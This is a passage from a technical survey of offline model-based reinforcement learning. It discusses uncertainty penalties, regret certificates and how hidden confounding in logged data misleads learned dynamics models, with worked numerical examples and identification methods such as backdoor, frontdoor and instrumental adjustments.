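Here u(s,a) is an upper bound on the model's error for that state and action, and λ converts that error into lost return. If u really is an upper bound everywhere, a policy's penalized return in the model is never higher than its true return. The policy $\hat{\pi}$ that maximizes the penalized return then satisfies:

$$J(\hat{\pi}) \;\ge\; \max_{\pi}\left\{ J(\pi) - 2\lambda\, \varepsilon_u(\pi) \right\}$$

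where $\varepsilon_u(\pi)$ is the discounted total of u along the policy's simulated path. The learned policy therefore does nearly as well as any policy that stays where u is small, including the behaviour policy. With Model 1's actual errors as u and λ = 1, the penalized estimates are 0.61 − 0.01 = 0.60 for A and 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 for B, and the planner correctly chooses A.

In practice, nobody knows the model's actual errors. MOPO trains several neural networks that each predict a mean and a spread for the next state, and uses the largest predicted spread as u. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate has no guarantee and leave λ for the user to set. Other methods measure how much the networks' predictions disagree. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) describes a gap between theory and practice, in which the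 theory requires a bound on the model's distance from the true dynamics but the algorithms use various heuristics.

*MOReL* (2020) uses a cutoff where MOPO uses a gradual penalty. It divides state-action pairs into known and unknown, and sends any simulated trajectory that reaches an unknown pair to a permanent HALT state with reward −κ. As *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, a pair counts as unknown when the ensemble's predictions for it differ by more than a threshold. A policy trained with MOPO can therefore take a few risky steps and return to familiar states, whereas in MOReL a single such step ends the simulation.

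### Are penalties still necessary?

Penalties remain common. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) describes penalties based on ensemble disagreement as typical of existing methods, and *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO for real robots. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) reproduces the training setup from that work. Without a penalty, the policy earned more reward inside the model but visited more uncertain states. A larger penalty brought the predicted reward closer to the reward under the simulator's own dynamics, but also lowered the predicted reward.

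The strongest evidence that penalties are optional comes from Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*. Their first example is a choice between two slot-machine arms. The log contains only pulls of the first arm, which pays out half the time. A large enough penalty makes the agent choose that arm forever. Their agent instead tries the other arm briefly after deployment and keeps it if it pays better. This trial loses a little reward if the new arm is worse and gains a lot if it is better.

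The full method, NEUBAY, trains an ensemble of 100 models and treats each as a possible version of the real environment. It picks one model for each simulated run and trains a policy with memory, which can adapt to what it observes after deployment. The simulations commonly last 64 to 512 steps, although the usual advice is to keep them short. Short simulations rely on a learned value function for everything after the last step, and its estimates tend to be too high. With γ = 0.99, the value function has a weight of 0.95 after five steps and 0.13 after 200. To limit compounding errors, NEUBAY normalizes the network's internal features and stops a simulation when ensemble disagreement exceeds the highest level found in the log.

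On 12 locomotion datasets from D4RL, a standard offline benchmark where a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100, NEUBAY averaged 80.1. The best method with explicit pessimism averaged 83.6. Adding a small penalty to NEUBAY left its average almost unchanged, while a large one cut it to 57.4. Results varied widely across datasets. On one dataset from a one-legged hopping robot, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. NEUBAY was among the best methods on only three of the 15 datasets with medium quality and narrow coverage. Ni and colleagues also tuned two settings per dataset by testing policies in the real environment, which is common in benchmarks but impossible for an actual offline learner.

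Other recent methods also drop the uncertainty penalty. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) samples from a range of plausible models and argues that pessimism may prevent a policy from generalizing. *Inference Time Policy Optimization for Offline RL with Differentiable World Models* (Deb, Wright and Banerjee, 2026) adjusts the policy before each real action by simulating a few steps ahead. But it starts with a policy trained to stay close to the logged actions, so some caution remains.

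The evidence therefore suggests that penalties are one option among several, and that the best choice depends on the data. Many datasets don't require an explicit penalty, especially those with broad coverage or poor behaviour policies. A penalty can still help substantially when coverage is narrow, but it doesn't always. Adding one to NEUBAY made its already weak results worse on a set of maze tasks. Even without a penalty, NEUBAY uses ensemble disagreement to determine when a simulation is no longer reliable.

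### CURE: checking whether the data support a decision

*Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) is one of the most complete current treatments of the coverage problem. It studies models that generate a video of the outcome from a scene x and an action a. The planner chooses one action for the whole video, and its regret is the difference in expected utility between the best action and the one it chose. The paper's method is called CURE (Certify, Upweight, Rollout, Explore).

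CURE is based on a bound on regret:

$$\text{Reg}(\pi) \;\le\; \varepsilon\, \lVert \alpha_{\pi^*} - \alpha_{\pi} \rVert + \mathbb{E}\left[\hat{u}(x,a^*) - \hat{u}_{\pi}(x)\right]$$

The predicted utility of action a is û(x,a), and $\hat{u}_{\pi}$ is its average over the planner's choices. The error ε is the root-mean-square difference between true and predicted utility over the training data. The average difference across the actions in each scene is subtracted first, because an error that is equal for every action does not change their ranking. The density ratio $\alpha_{\pi}(x,a) = \pi(a|x)/\pi_b(a|x)$ is how many times as often a policy takes an action as the behaviour policy $\pi_b$ did. The product in the first term is large when the model is inaccurate and the planner differs from the best policy on rarely logged actions. The last term is the predicted utility lost when the planner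 does not take the best action.

The bound depends on the best policy, which is unknown, so CURE compares the planner with each fixed action b instead:

$$\text{Cert}_b = \mathbb{E}\left[\hat{u}_{\pi}(x) - \hat{u}(x,b)\right] - \hat{\varepsilon}\, \lVert \hat{\alpha}_b - \hat{\alpha}_{\pi} \rVert$$

This certificate is the predicted gain over b minus an allowance for model error and limited support. CURE certifies a model if the certificate is above −τ for every b, where τ is a chosen tolerance. In the A/B example with B at 1% of the log, the difference in density ratios has a norm of about 10. Model 1 has a centred error of 0.245, so its predicted gain of 0.19 from choosing B gives a certificate of −2.27. Model 2 has a centred error of 0.03, so its predicted gain of 0.24 from choosing A gives a certificate of −0.06. With a tolerance of 0.1, only Model 2 passes.

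The rest of the method decides what to do next:

1. CURE trains three versions of the model and tests each with the certificate. One uses the ordinary loss, one gives more weight to rare actions, and one is trained further on the actions that the planner prefers.
2. If none passes and low support is the likely reason, CURE collects new examples of the actions with the largest shortfall in the data, then retrains.
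3. Of the versions that pass, it keeps the one with the largest margin.
4. If the predicted utilities of several well-supported actions are too close to separate, it simulates those actions more times.

Kim and colleagues tested the certificate on Language-Table, a task where a robot pushes blocks across a table. They scaled regret so that the best available action scores 0 and a random action averages 1. In the simulated version, the 22% of decisions that passed had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the others. When they selected the same share of decisions by a standard measure of video quality, the selected decisions had an average regret of 0.49, worse than the 0.26 for the rest. The certificate's correlation with regret was −0.67 overall but only −0.40 among decisions made with the same model, so some of its success comes from separating good models from bad ones. Video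 quality had almost no correlation with regret among decisions made with the same model.

The full method was tested on four tasks with three levels of support, defined by the share of logged clips in which the behaviour policy departed from its default action:

| Average regret | 0.5% of clips | 5% of clips | 25% of clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 0.693 | 0.257 | 0.126 |
| Pessimistic score from ten models | 0.428 | 0.236 | 0.127 |
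| CURE without new data | 0.605 | 0.178 | 0.107 |
| CURE | 0.385 | 0.178 | 0.107 |

At the lowest level of support, most of the improvement came from 300 new clips. The pessimistic method had these clips too, so the fair comparison is between regrets of 0.428 and 0.385. An offline learner could not collect them, so its regret would be 0.605. CURE also simulated each action 16 times, while the pessimistic method simulated each only four times. With four simulations per action, CURE's regret was 0.192 at the middle level of support and 0.121 at the highest, where its lead nearly disappeared.

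All of this assumes that the observational and interventional distributions of outcomes are the same, which rules out hidden confounding. Kim and colleagues state this assumption when they set up the problem.

In the clinic example, the assumption fails. A model that perfectly fits the clinic's records predicts a recovery rate of 0% for treatment A and 37.5% for treatment B, so the planner chooses B. CURE estimates the model's error on held-out records from the same physicians and finds an error of zero. The certificate for B over A is therefore the full predicted gain of 0.375, and B passes. But the true rates are 40% for A and 30% for B. The regret bound still holds with the true error of 0.2375, which gives a bound of about 0.22 against an actual regret of 0.10, but the clinic's records provide no way to estimate that error.

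### Why agreement between models does not rule out confounding

The other remedies fail in the clinic for the same reason. They measure accuracy against the logged outcomes, which misrepresent the effects of the treatments. A value-aware loss compares predictions with these outcomes, so a model that fits them perfectly gets the best possible score. The classifier in Mismatched No More cannot distinguish that model's transitions from the logged ones, so the model receives no penalty.

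An uncertainty penalty allows for errors in the model, but it can miss errors that more data would not correct. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that such penalties typically measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited data. Suppose we train an ensemble by giving each model a different random sample of the clinic's records. Every model estimates a recovery rate of 0% for A. Their estimates for B vary by about 1.7 percentage points with 1,000 patients and 0.17 points with 100,000, but they converge on 37.5% instead of the true 30%.

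Even without confounding, models in an ensemble can agree misleadingly because they share the same errors. *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (2025) shows that when all the networks in an ensemble have the same systematic bias, the ensemble can underestimate its epistemic uncertainty and attribute the error to randomness in the data. A more flexible model might remove that bias, but it would not help the clinic, where the models already fit the records perfectly.

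*Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (Pace, Yèche and colleagues, 2023) explains the limit by considering different worlds that could have produced the same log. One is the clinic described earlier, where A is the better treatment. In another, age has no effect, A never works and B cures 37.5% of patients. Both worlds produce the same distribution of treatments and recoveries, but the best treatment differs. The models in an ordinary ensemble all estimate that one distribution, so their disagreement does not measure the difference between the worlds.

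Pace and colleagues also tested this in a simulation of sepsis treatment, using a log that omitted whether patients had diabetes. More data reduced epistemic uncertainty but did not remove the uncertainty due to confounding, which they estimated separately by comparing models with different assumptions about the hidden variable.

Pessimism can favour the wrong action. The clinic gave B to four times as many patients as A, so a penalty that shrinks with the square root of the number of examples is twice as large for A. In a small log, this difference in penalties adds to B's false advantage. In a very large log, both penalties almost vanish and the planner still chooses B.

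## How does a hidden confounder make an accurate model wrong about actions?

A planner must predict what would happen if it took an action, but a model fitted to a log describes what happened when someone else chose that action. Bareinboim and colleagues call these "doing" and "seeing", and place them on different levels of Pearl's hierarchy. In the clinic example, where the patient's age alone determined the treatment, confusing the two reversed the ranking of two treatments. A weaker dependence on an unrecorded variable can have the same effect, and a short calculation gives the size of the error.

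### Two transition laws from one causal graph

Wang and colleagues model confounding by adding a variable w to the Markov decision process. At each step, the environment draws w from a distribution that depends on the current state s. The behaviour policy b(a|s,w) uses both s and w to choose the action a, and the next state follows P(s'|s,a,w). The log contains s, a and s', but not w. For example, a driver brakes because the road is icy, and the ice also makes an accident more likely. If the car's sensors do not record the ice, the log links braking to accidents without showing whether braking causes them.

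Among the logged cases with state s and action a, the distribution of next states is an average over the values of w that occurred in those cases:

$$P(s'|s,a) = \sum_w P(w|s,a)\, P(s'|s,a,w)$$

Bayes' rule gives the share of those cases that had each value of w:

$$P(w|s,a) = \frac{P(w|s)\, b(a|s,w)}{\sum_{w'} P(w'|s)\, b(a|s,w')}$$

Substituting this into the first equation gives the observational transition, where $\mathbb{E}_w$ is an average over the values of w that occur in state s:

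$$P(s'|s,a) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_w\left[P(s'|s,a,w)\, b(a|s,w)\right]}{\mathbb{E}_w\left[b(a|s,w)\right]}$$

The intervention do(a) deletes the arrows into the action. The action then carries no information about w, so w keeps its ordinary distribution P(w|s), and the interventional transition is simpler:

$$P(s'|s,do(a)) = \mathbb{E}_w\left[P(s'|s,a,w)\right]$$

Both formulas average the same probabilities P(s'|s,a,w), but with different weights. The observational transition gives more weight to the conditions in which the behaviour policy was likely to choose a. Subtracting one from the other gives the error exactly:

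$$P(s'|s,a) - P(s'|s,do(a)) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_w\left(P(s'|s,a,w),\, b(a|s,w)\right)}{\mathbb{E}_w\left[b(a|s,w)\right]}$$

The covariance is positive if the behaviour policy tended to choose the action when it was likely to lead to s'. An action therefore looks better than it is in data from an expert who uses it only when it works, and a drug looks worse than it is in data from a doctor who reserves it for the sickest patients.

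*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) requires the Bellman equation to use the interventional transition when the policy being evaluated cannot observe w.

### The windy corridor

*Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Bo and Zhang, 2026) uses a task in which an agent must reach a goal without touching lava. A short route runs beside the lava, where an unfavourable wind can push the agent in, and a longer route avoids it. The demonstrator whose trips make up the log can observe the wind, but the learner cannot.

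The following numbers are illustrative and simpler than those in the paper. The wind is good on half of all trips. The demonstrator takes the short route 90% of the time in good wind and 10% of the time in bad wind, and otherwise takes the long route. The short route succeeds only in good wind, while the long route succeeds 70% of the time in any wind. A typical log of 200 trips then looks like this, except that the log does not record the wind:

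| Route | 100 trips in good wind | 100 trips in bad wind | Success in the log | Success if the learner always takes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 90 trips, 90 successes | 10 trips, 0 successes | 90% | 50% |
| Long | 10 trips, 7 successes | 90 trips, 63 successes | 70% | 70% |

The formulas give the same rates for the short route:

$$P(\text{success}|\text{short}) = \frac{0.5 \times 1 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9$$

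$$P(\text{success}|do(\text{short})) = 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.5$$

A planner that estimates success rates directly from the log predicts 90% success on the short route and takes it every time, but succeeds on only 50% of trips. Always taking the long route would succeed on 70%, so the planner's suboptimality gap is 20 percentage points. The learned policy also does much worse than the demonstrator's, which succeeded on 160 of the 200 trips, or 80%.

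The mistake is to treat the planner's choice of route as evidence about the wind. The wind was good 90% of the time when the demonstrator chose the short route, but it is good only its usual 50% of the time when the planner does. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) calls the same error a "delusion" in sequence models, which predict the next item in a sequence and can also generate actions. An agent that uses such a model to act can mistake its own actions for evidence about its task.

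Copying the demonstrator would not solve the problem either. A learner that took each route half the time, as the demonstrator did, would succeed on only 60% of trips, because its choices would be unrelated to the wind. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, makes the general point that matching how often a demonstrator takes each action does not reproduce the demonstrator's results if those actions depended on private information.

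Confounding does not always change the decision. Suppose the demonstrator takes the short route with probability p in good wind and 1 − p in bad wind. The short route's success rate in the log is then p, and the planner wrongly prefers that route only if p is above 0.7. With p = 0.6, the logged success rate is 10 points too high, but the planner still correctly takes the long route.

Huang and colleagues also show which information is missing, using an equation that splits the interventional transition by what the demonstrator actually did. In the illustration, the demonstrator took the short route on half the trips and succeeded on 90% of them. On the other half, the demonstrator took the long route, and the short one would have worked only 10% of the time. If the short route were always taken, its success rate would be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Only the 90% can be estimated from the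 log, because the demonstrator never took the short route on the other half of the trips.

### Confounding in the actual experiments

In Huang and colleagues' own version of the corridor, the wind affects the demonstrator's timing instead of the choice of route. The demonstrator picks the short route 95% of the time, regardless of the wind. The environment then draws a new wind at every step, with a 10% chance of it blowing towards the lava. At each of six exposed positions, the demonstrator waits if the wind is dangerous and otherwise moves forward. Of 1,000 logged trips, 952 followed the short route, and none ended in the lava.

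The log therefore contains no evidence that moving forward beside the lava is dangerous. Three of the four standard methods tested learned to take the short route and succeeded on 51.3% of trips with every random seed, close to the 53% chance of surviving six independent 10% risks. The long route was safe but took about 39 steps instead of 13.

The result was even closer in a second maze, whose shortcut crosses three swamp cells. Each cell has a 30% chance of being active at any step, and an active cell traps the agent. The chance of finding all three inactive is 0.7³, or 34.3%. Three of the four standard methods never took the detour and succeeded 34.7% of the time.

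These methods all learn which actions to take directly from the log, without planning with a learned dynamics model. But they treat the recorded next states as the results of the recorded actions, as would a dynamics model trained on the same log. The experiments use artificial mazes with confounding built in, so they show that the error can be large, but not how often it is this large in practice.

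### When the two laws agree

The covariance in the error formula is zero if the confounder doesn't affect the result of the action. The logged success rate for the long route is therefore correct, because the wind didn't affect that rate even though it influenced the demonstrator's decision to take the route.

The covariance is also zero if the behaviour policy ignored the confounder. *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* (Gasse, Grasset and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a door, two buttons and a light that is red 60% of the time and green otherwise. Button A opens the door when the light is red, and button B when it is green. If a colour-blind person presses the buttons, A works 60% of the time in the log and B 40%, which are the correct rates for anyone who cannot see the colour.

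If the logged person sees the light and always presses the matching button, every press opens the door. Both buttons then appear to work perfectly, which overstates A's success rate by 40 points and B's by 60, and hides that A is the better choice for a colour-blind learner. Gasse and colleagues conclude that someone who doesn't know whether the logged person could see the light cannot recover the buttons' true effects from the presses and results alone.

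In practice, the risk depends on whether the people who produced the log had information that the learner lacks. Gasse and colleagues consider this unlikely for logs of people playing Atari games, because the players respond to the same picture and sound that the learner receives. It is much more likely in driving. A driver brakes on seeing a pedestrian who is about to cross, but the car's camera has a narrower view and detects the pedestrian only in front of the car. In the log, pedestrians therefore appear after the driver brakes, so a robot trained to avoid collisions might learn never to brake.

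Liao and colleagues give examples from other fields. Past prices and stock levels can reflect unrecorded market conditions or managers' judgement. Medical records may omit the context of a patient's move to comfort care, and a policy learned from them may then copy the accompanying withdrawal of treatment.

Yu lists three conditions that together make the observational and interventional distributions equal:

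- **Consistency.** When someone took action a, the recorded outcome is the one that a produces.
- **Conditional exchangeability.** Among cases with the same recorded history, the choice of action is unrelated to the outcomes that each action would have produced.
- **Positivity.** Every action that the planner considers has some chance of appearing in the log for that history.

Positivity requires coverage, and conditional exchangeability requires that there be no hidden confounding. The corridor example satisfies positivity because each route makes up half the log, but it violates exchangeability because the demonstrator took the short route mostly when it was going to succeed.

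A model can create the same problem by leaving out a variable that is in the log. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) studies partial models, which save computation by predicting only some of what the agent will observe. In the paper's example, an agent that visits a forest meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear with equal probability. Hugging the teddy gives a reward of 1, hugging the grizzly gives −0.5 and running away gives 0. The true average reward for visiting the forest and hugging either bear is therefore 0.25.

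Suppose the agent's past experience consists mostly of hugging teddies and running from grizzlies. A model that predicts reward from the sequence of actions, without the type of bear as an input, will predict a reward of nearly 1 for "visit the forest, then hug". If the agent can also stay at home for a reward of 0.6, a planner using this model will choose the forest. This is the wrong choice, because even an agent that looks at the bear before deciding gets an average reward of only 0.5 there.

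The agent observed the bear, so the bear is not strictly a hidden confounder, and a model that includes it avoids the error. A behaviour policy that hugs or runs regardless of the bear would also avoid the error, but Rezende and colleagues point out that such a policy needs an enormous amount of data to reach the interesting states in a complex environment.

### Why held-out data do not reveal the error

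With hidden confounding, the usual check on held-out data can favour the wrong model, because the held-out trips come from the same demonstrator. Here are two models of the short route in the illustrative corridor, scored by their average negative log-likelihood (lower is better):

| Predicted success on the short route | Loss on held-out short trips | Loss when the learner sets the route |
|---|---|---|
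| 90% | 0.325 | 1.204 |
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The model that matches the log has less than half the loss of the causally correct one on held-out data. The causally correct model has the lower loss only when the learner takes the short route regardless of the wind, and an offline learner cannot run that test. Cross-validation and a larger test set do not correct the ranking, because they also use trips whose route the demonstrator chose.

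Yu proves that no analysis of the log can solve this in general, even when the log covers every action. The proof uses two environments, like the two possible clinics described earlier. A hidden variable Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the demonstrator always chooses the action A = Z. In one environment the outcome equals A, and in the other it equals Z. Both produce the same log, in which half the cases have action 0 and outcome 0 and the other half have action 1 and outcome 1. If the learner sets the action to 1, the outcome is always 1 in the first environment but is 1 only half the time in the second. Any statistic computed from the log has the same distribution in both, so it can't show which environment produced the data.

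Held-out data from a different behaviour policy can be more informative. If a second demonstrator responded less strongly to the wind, with p = 0.6, the short route would succeed on only 60% of that person's trips, far below the model's prediction of 90%. Neither figure is the interventional rate, but the difference is a warning sign of confounding, because without confounding the transition probabilities would not depend on who chose the action. A change in the environment could also cause such a difference.

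### Why a larger log does not help

As in the clinic, more data reduce random error but leave the estimate centred on the wrong rate, here 90% instead of 50%. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos call conventional model learning "fundamentally inconsistent" in this situation. In statistics, an estimator is inconsistent if it does not converge to the right value as the data grow.

A larger log can make the right decision less likely. With ten logged trips on each route, there is about a 7% chance that the long route happens to have the higher success rate in the log, in which case the planner correctly chooses it. With 100 trips on each, the chance is below 0.1%.

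Rezende and colleagues note that, in general, a model cannot learn the interventional distribution from observational data under hidden confounding, however much data it has or however expressive it is. Song and Cai (2026) prove a lower bound on the resulting error in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*. When the agent sets the action, the predictor with the lowest possible squared error on the observational distribution has an error of at least the average squared difference between its prediction and the true interventional mean.

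In the corridor, if success counts as 1 and failure as 0, this difference is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the bound is 0.16. When the learner sets the route, the predictor's total squared error on the short route is 0.41. Of this, 0.25 comes from the unpredictable wind and would remain even with a correct model, and the other 0.16 comes from confounding.

The error can also build up over several steps. Suppose the agent has to pass through three such corridors, each with its own wind. The model predicts that taking the short route each time will succeed with probability 0.9³, or 73%. The true probability is 0.5³, or 12.5%, compared with 34% for the long routes. Song and Cai derive the size of this effect for linear systems and show that an error can grow, shrink or cancel out, depending on how the steps affect one another.

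This calculation assumes, as Wang and colleagues do, that the environment draws a new confounder at each step. If one wind lasted all day, an agent that got through the first corridor would know that the wind was good. Earlier results would help predict later ones, so the recorded state would no longer satisfy the Markov property. Under their assumption, averaging over the confounder leaves an ordinary Markov decision process, so a dynamics model of the usual form would be adequate if the learner could estimate the interventional transition.

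### Why recorded variables are different

A spurious correlation among recorded variables can also mislead a model that predicts well, but data can correct it. In the self-driving example from Ding and colleagues, the log records both brightness and traffic. Even a few nights with heavy traffic allow the learner to compare dark, busy roads with bright, busy ones and determine which variable matters. A model that relied on brightness would predict poorly on a test set of such nights.

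Those exceptions may already be in the log, but they are rare, so ordinary training gives them little weight. *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) tests giving them more weight by training more often on logged transitions where the model is uncertain or has a high loss. It finds evidence that this produces a less causally confused model in far fewer training steps than uniform sampling.

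The same technique would not work in the corridor example. The high-loss trips there are the 10% of short trips that failed. Giving each of them nine times the usual weight would bring the estimated success rate down to the correct 50%, but we could not work out that weight from the log, because it depends on how often the wind is bad and how the demonstrator responded to it.

Resani and Shi (2026), in *Do-JEPA*, tested a case where the model could observe irrelevant variables. In their synthetic system, an action pushes one of four objects, and three nuisance variables have no effect on the objects. During training, a hidden context made the nuisance variables correlate with the action at 0.95. The test data reversed this correlation. A model designed to identify the single variable that each action directly changes instead chose a nuisance variable in every test case.

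They corrected this by running a simulator twice from the same saved state, once with the logged action and once with a reference action, and training the model on the difference between the two runs. With this training and an adjusted model setting, the model identified the right object in 99.95% of test cases. On the reversed data, its prediction error was about 60% lower than the uncorrected model's.

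Rerunning a saved state with a different action is an intervention, so it would work for a hidden confounder too. Both runs share the same hidden conditions, and the simulator sets the action regardless of them. In the corridor, this would mean sending an agent down the short route on the days when the demonstrator avoided it. But it requires a simulator that can restore the exact state, including everything the log leaves out, so a hospital with only its past records cannot do it.

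## When can the effects of actions be recovered from confounded logs, and what if they cannot?

A hospital that cannot treat the same patients again with different actions has to infer the interventional transition from its logs. Identification means showing how to compute this transition from the distribution of the recorded data, under stated assumptions about how the data arose. If identification succeeds, the only remaining error is sampling error, which shrinks as the log grows. If it fails, the log can still narrow the effect of an action to a range. The log alone can rarely confirm the assumptions.

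### Recording the confounder

The simplest remedy is to record the confounder, or enough of it. Let u be the recorded part. The backdoor adjustment averages the logged outcomes over u with its ordinary weights:

$$P(s'|s,do(a)) = \sum_u P(u|s)\, P(s'|s,a,u)$$

In the windy corridor example, a log that included the wind would show that all 90 short trips in good wind succeeded and all 10 in bad wind failed. The wind is good half the time, so adjusting for it gives the correct success rate, 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 50%.

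The formula requires u to block every path in the causal graph that connects the action to the next state through an arrow into the action. It also requires that the action not influence u. For example, adjusting for a patient's temperature after treatment would remove the part of the treatment's effect that came from lowering the temperature. Finally, each action must appear in the log at every value of u. In the clinic from Bareinboim and colleagues, releasing the patients' ages would not be enough, because no young patient received treatment A.

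Wang and colleagues build this adjustment into an algorithm called DOVI (deconfounded optimistic value iteration), which combines a log that includes u with online experience in which the agent cannot observe u. DOVI describes each logged case by d features, φ(s,a,u), and assumes that transition probabilities and average rewards are linear in them. For online experience, it uses ψ(s,a), the average of those features over u. Both kinds of data share one set of weights, so a logged case can improve the estimate without the demonstrator's reasons for acting biasing it.

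DOVI also gives a bonus to uncertain actions, since it is free to explore. Its guarantee concerns regret, the sum of the suboptimality gaps over K online episodes of H steps each. With n logged episodes and T = HK online steps, the regret is, with probability at least 1 − 5ζ/2, no more than:

$$C\,\Delta_H \sqrt{d^3 H^3 T}\,\sqrt{\log\big(d(T+nH)/\zeta\big)}$$

C is a constant, and Δ_H measures how much the online data add to what the adjusted log already provides. If the log is uninformative, Δ_H is only a logarithmic factor, and regret grows with the square root of T, as in the best purely online methods. When the data cover all the features evenly, Δ_H is about $\sqrt{K/(n+d)}$. The bound then grows like K/√n, so with n = K² logged episodes it stops growing with K, apart from logarithms. (Wang and colleagues state that Δ_H shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$ in that case, but their formula gives $n^{-1/4}$.)

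A purely offline learner can't run DOVI, but it can use the same adjustment to fit a dynamics model. The theory also assumes that the learner already knows either the distribution of u in each state or the averaged features ψ.

### Recording what the action does first

Sometimes nobody recorded the confounder, but the log includes an intermediate step m through which the action has its entire effect. The frontdoor adjustment uses this step:

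$$P(s'|s,do(a)) = \sum_m P(m|s,a) \sum_{a'} P(a'|s)\, P(s'|s,a',m)$$

For example, suppose half of a doctor's patients are severely ill and the rest mildly ill, but the records omit severity. The doctor prescribes a drug to 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones. Of the patients with a prescription, 80% take the drug. Of those without one, 20% get the drug elsewhere and take it. Taking it raises the chance of recovery from 30% to 50% in severe cases and from 70% to 90% in mild ones.

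| | Recovery in the log | Recovery if the doctor did this for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribe | 54% | 66% |
| Do not prescribe | 66% | 54% |

The recovery rates in the log rank the two options in the wrong order, but the log also records who took the drug. Among patients with a prescription, the recovery rate was 58% for those who took the drug and 38% for those who did not. Among the others, the rates were 82% and 62%. Half of all patients had a prescription, so the inner sum is 70% for taking the drug and 50% for not taking it. Prescribing to everyone therefore gives a recovery rate of 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% = 66%.

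This works only if the prescription has no other effect, such as reassuring the patient, and if severity does not influence who takes the drug. If sicker patients take it more reliably, severity also confounds the intermediate step.

Wang and colleagues extend DOVI to this case by treating m as an additional step, which doubles the length of each episode. The regret bound keeps its form, except that a sum of two terms replaces Δ_H. However, the theory again requires known features or a known distribution, and here both involve the unrecorded confounder, so a learner would rarely have either in practice.

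### Using indirect measurements

A proxy is a recorded quantity that carries information about the confounder. Suppose the corridor's log omits the wind but includes a weather forecast and the position of a flag. Each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Here is what the log would show for short trips:

| | Flag indicates good wind | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Short trips with a good forecast | 78.4% | 97.3% |
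| Short trips with a bad forecast | 61.5% | 69.2% |

Both columns depend on how often the wind was good, so they change together. For each percentage point that the flag column falls, success falls by 1.67 points. Over all trips, the flag indicates good wind 50% of the time. Extending this trend from 61.5% down to 50% lowers success from 69.2% to 50%, which is the correct rate for an agent that always takes the short route.

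Researchers call such a line, or its more complex equivalents, a bridge function. Finding the line requires a forecast that is related to the wind, since otherwise the two rows would be identical and would not determine it. The forecast must also have no effect on success except through the choice of route, and the flag must not respond to the route or the forecast.

Venkatesh and Malikopoulos apply this idea to model-based learning without extra instruments such as flags. They use the patient's previous and current recorded states as proxies for a hidden context that influences treatments, rewards and transitions. If Y is the recorded state and b marks distributions estimated from the log, the reward distribution under a new policy π is:

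$$P^{\pi}(r_t) = \sum_{y_{0:t},\,a_{0:t}} \Big(\prod_{k=0}^{t} \pi(a_k|y_k)\Big)\, P^b(r_t, y_t|Y_{t-1}, a_t) \prod_{k=0}^{t} W_k$$

$$W_k = P^b(Y_k|Y_{k-1},a_k)^{-1}\, P^b(Y_k, y_{k-1}|Y_{k-2},a_{k-1})$$

Capital Y's stand for all possible values at once, so these terms are vectors and matrices. W_0 has a slightly different form and uses an additional observation from before the first step. Inverting the matrix serves the same purpose as finding the line in the flag example, and it is possible only if the previous state is informative enough about the current hidden state. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos point out that this condition fails if the environment draws a new context at every step, because earlier observations then contain no information about the current context. The method therefore suits confounders that last, such as a patient's frailty, but not ones that change from step to step,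 such as wind.

Their correction covers only the reward. Their transition model is still averaged under the behaviour policy, so it gives the observational transition, while planning requires the interventional one. Suppose aggressive treatment improves the condition of 80% of low-risk patients and 40% of high-risk patients, the two groups are equal in size, and the doctor gives it to 30% of the first group and 90% of the second. The model then predicts that aggressive treatment leads to improvement in 50% of cases, although treating everyone would improve 60%. The planner would have the right reward for each health state but the wrong probability of reaching it, which affects every value that depends on future states. A lasting context also makes earlier states useful for predicting later ones, but a one-step model ignores them.

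The method was tested on a simulated intensive care unit with four health states, three treatment intensities and a hidden risk level that stays fixed over nine hours. The corrected model's policy earned about 1.4% more reward than the policy from a model fitted directly to the log. The directly fitted model predicted one step well, but its errors grew quickly over longer simulations. From the second step onwards, the corrected model predicted the distribution of health states more accurately.

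This is weak evidence for the theory. With four health states and two risk levels, there are eight full states but only four possible observations, so one of the matrices that the theorem inverts is not square. The theorem also doesn't explain the better state predictions, because it concerns only rewards. Those predictions may come from fitting the transitions and the policy together, which lets a change in the rewards alter the fitted transitions.

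### Using a nudge unrelated to the confounder

An instrument is a variable that influences the action, has no other effect on the outcome and shares no cause with it. Suppose someone puts up a warning sign at the entrance to the short route on randomly chosen days. The standard formula compares the days with and without the sign:

$$\text{effect of the short route} = \frac{\text{success with sign} - \text{success without sign}}{\text{share of short trips with sign} - \text{share of short trips without sign}}$$

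Suppose the sign lowers the demonstrator's use of the short route by five percentage points in either wind. The share of short trips falls from 50% to 45%, while success rises from 80% to 81%. The formula gives 0.01 / −0.05 = −0.2, so taking the short route instead of the long one lowers the success rate by 20 percentage points, which is the true effect.

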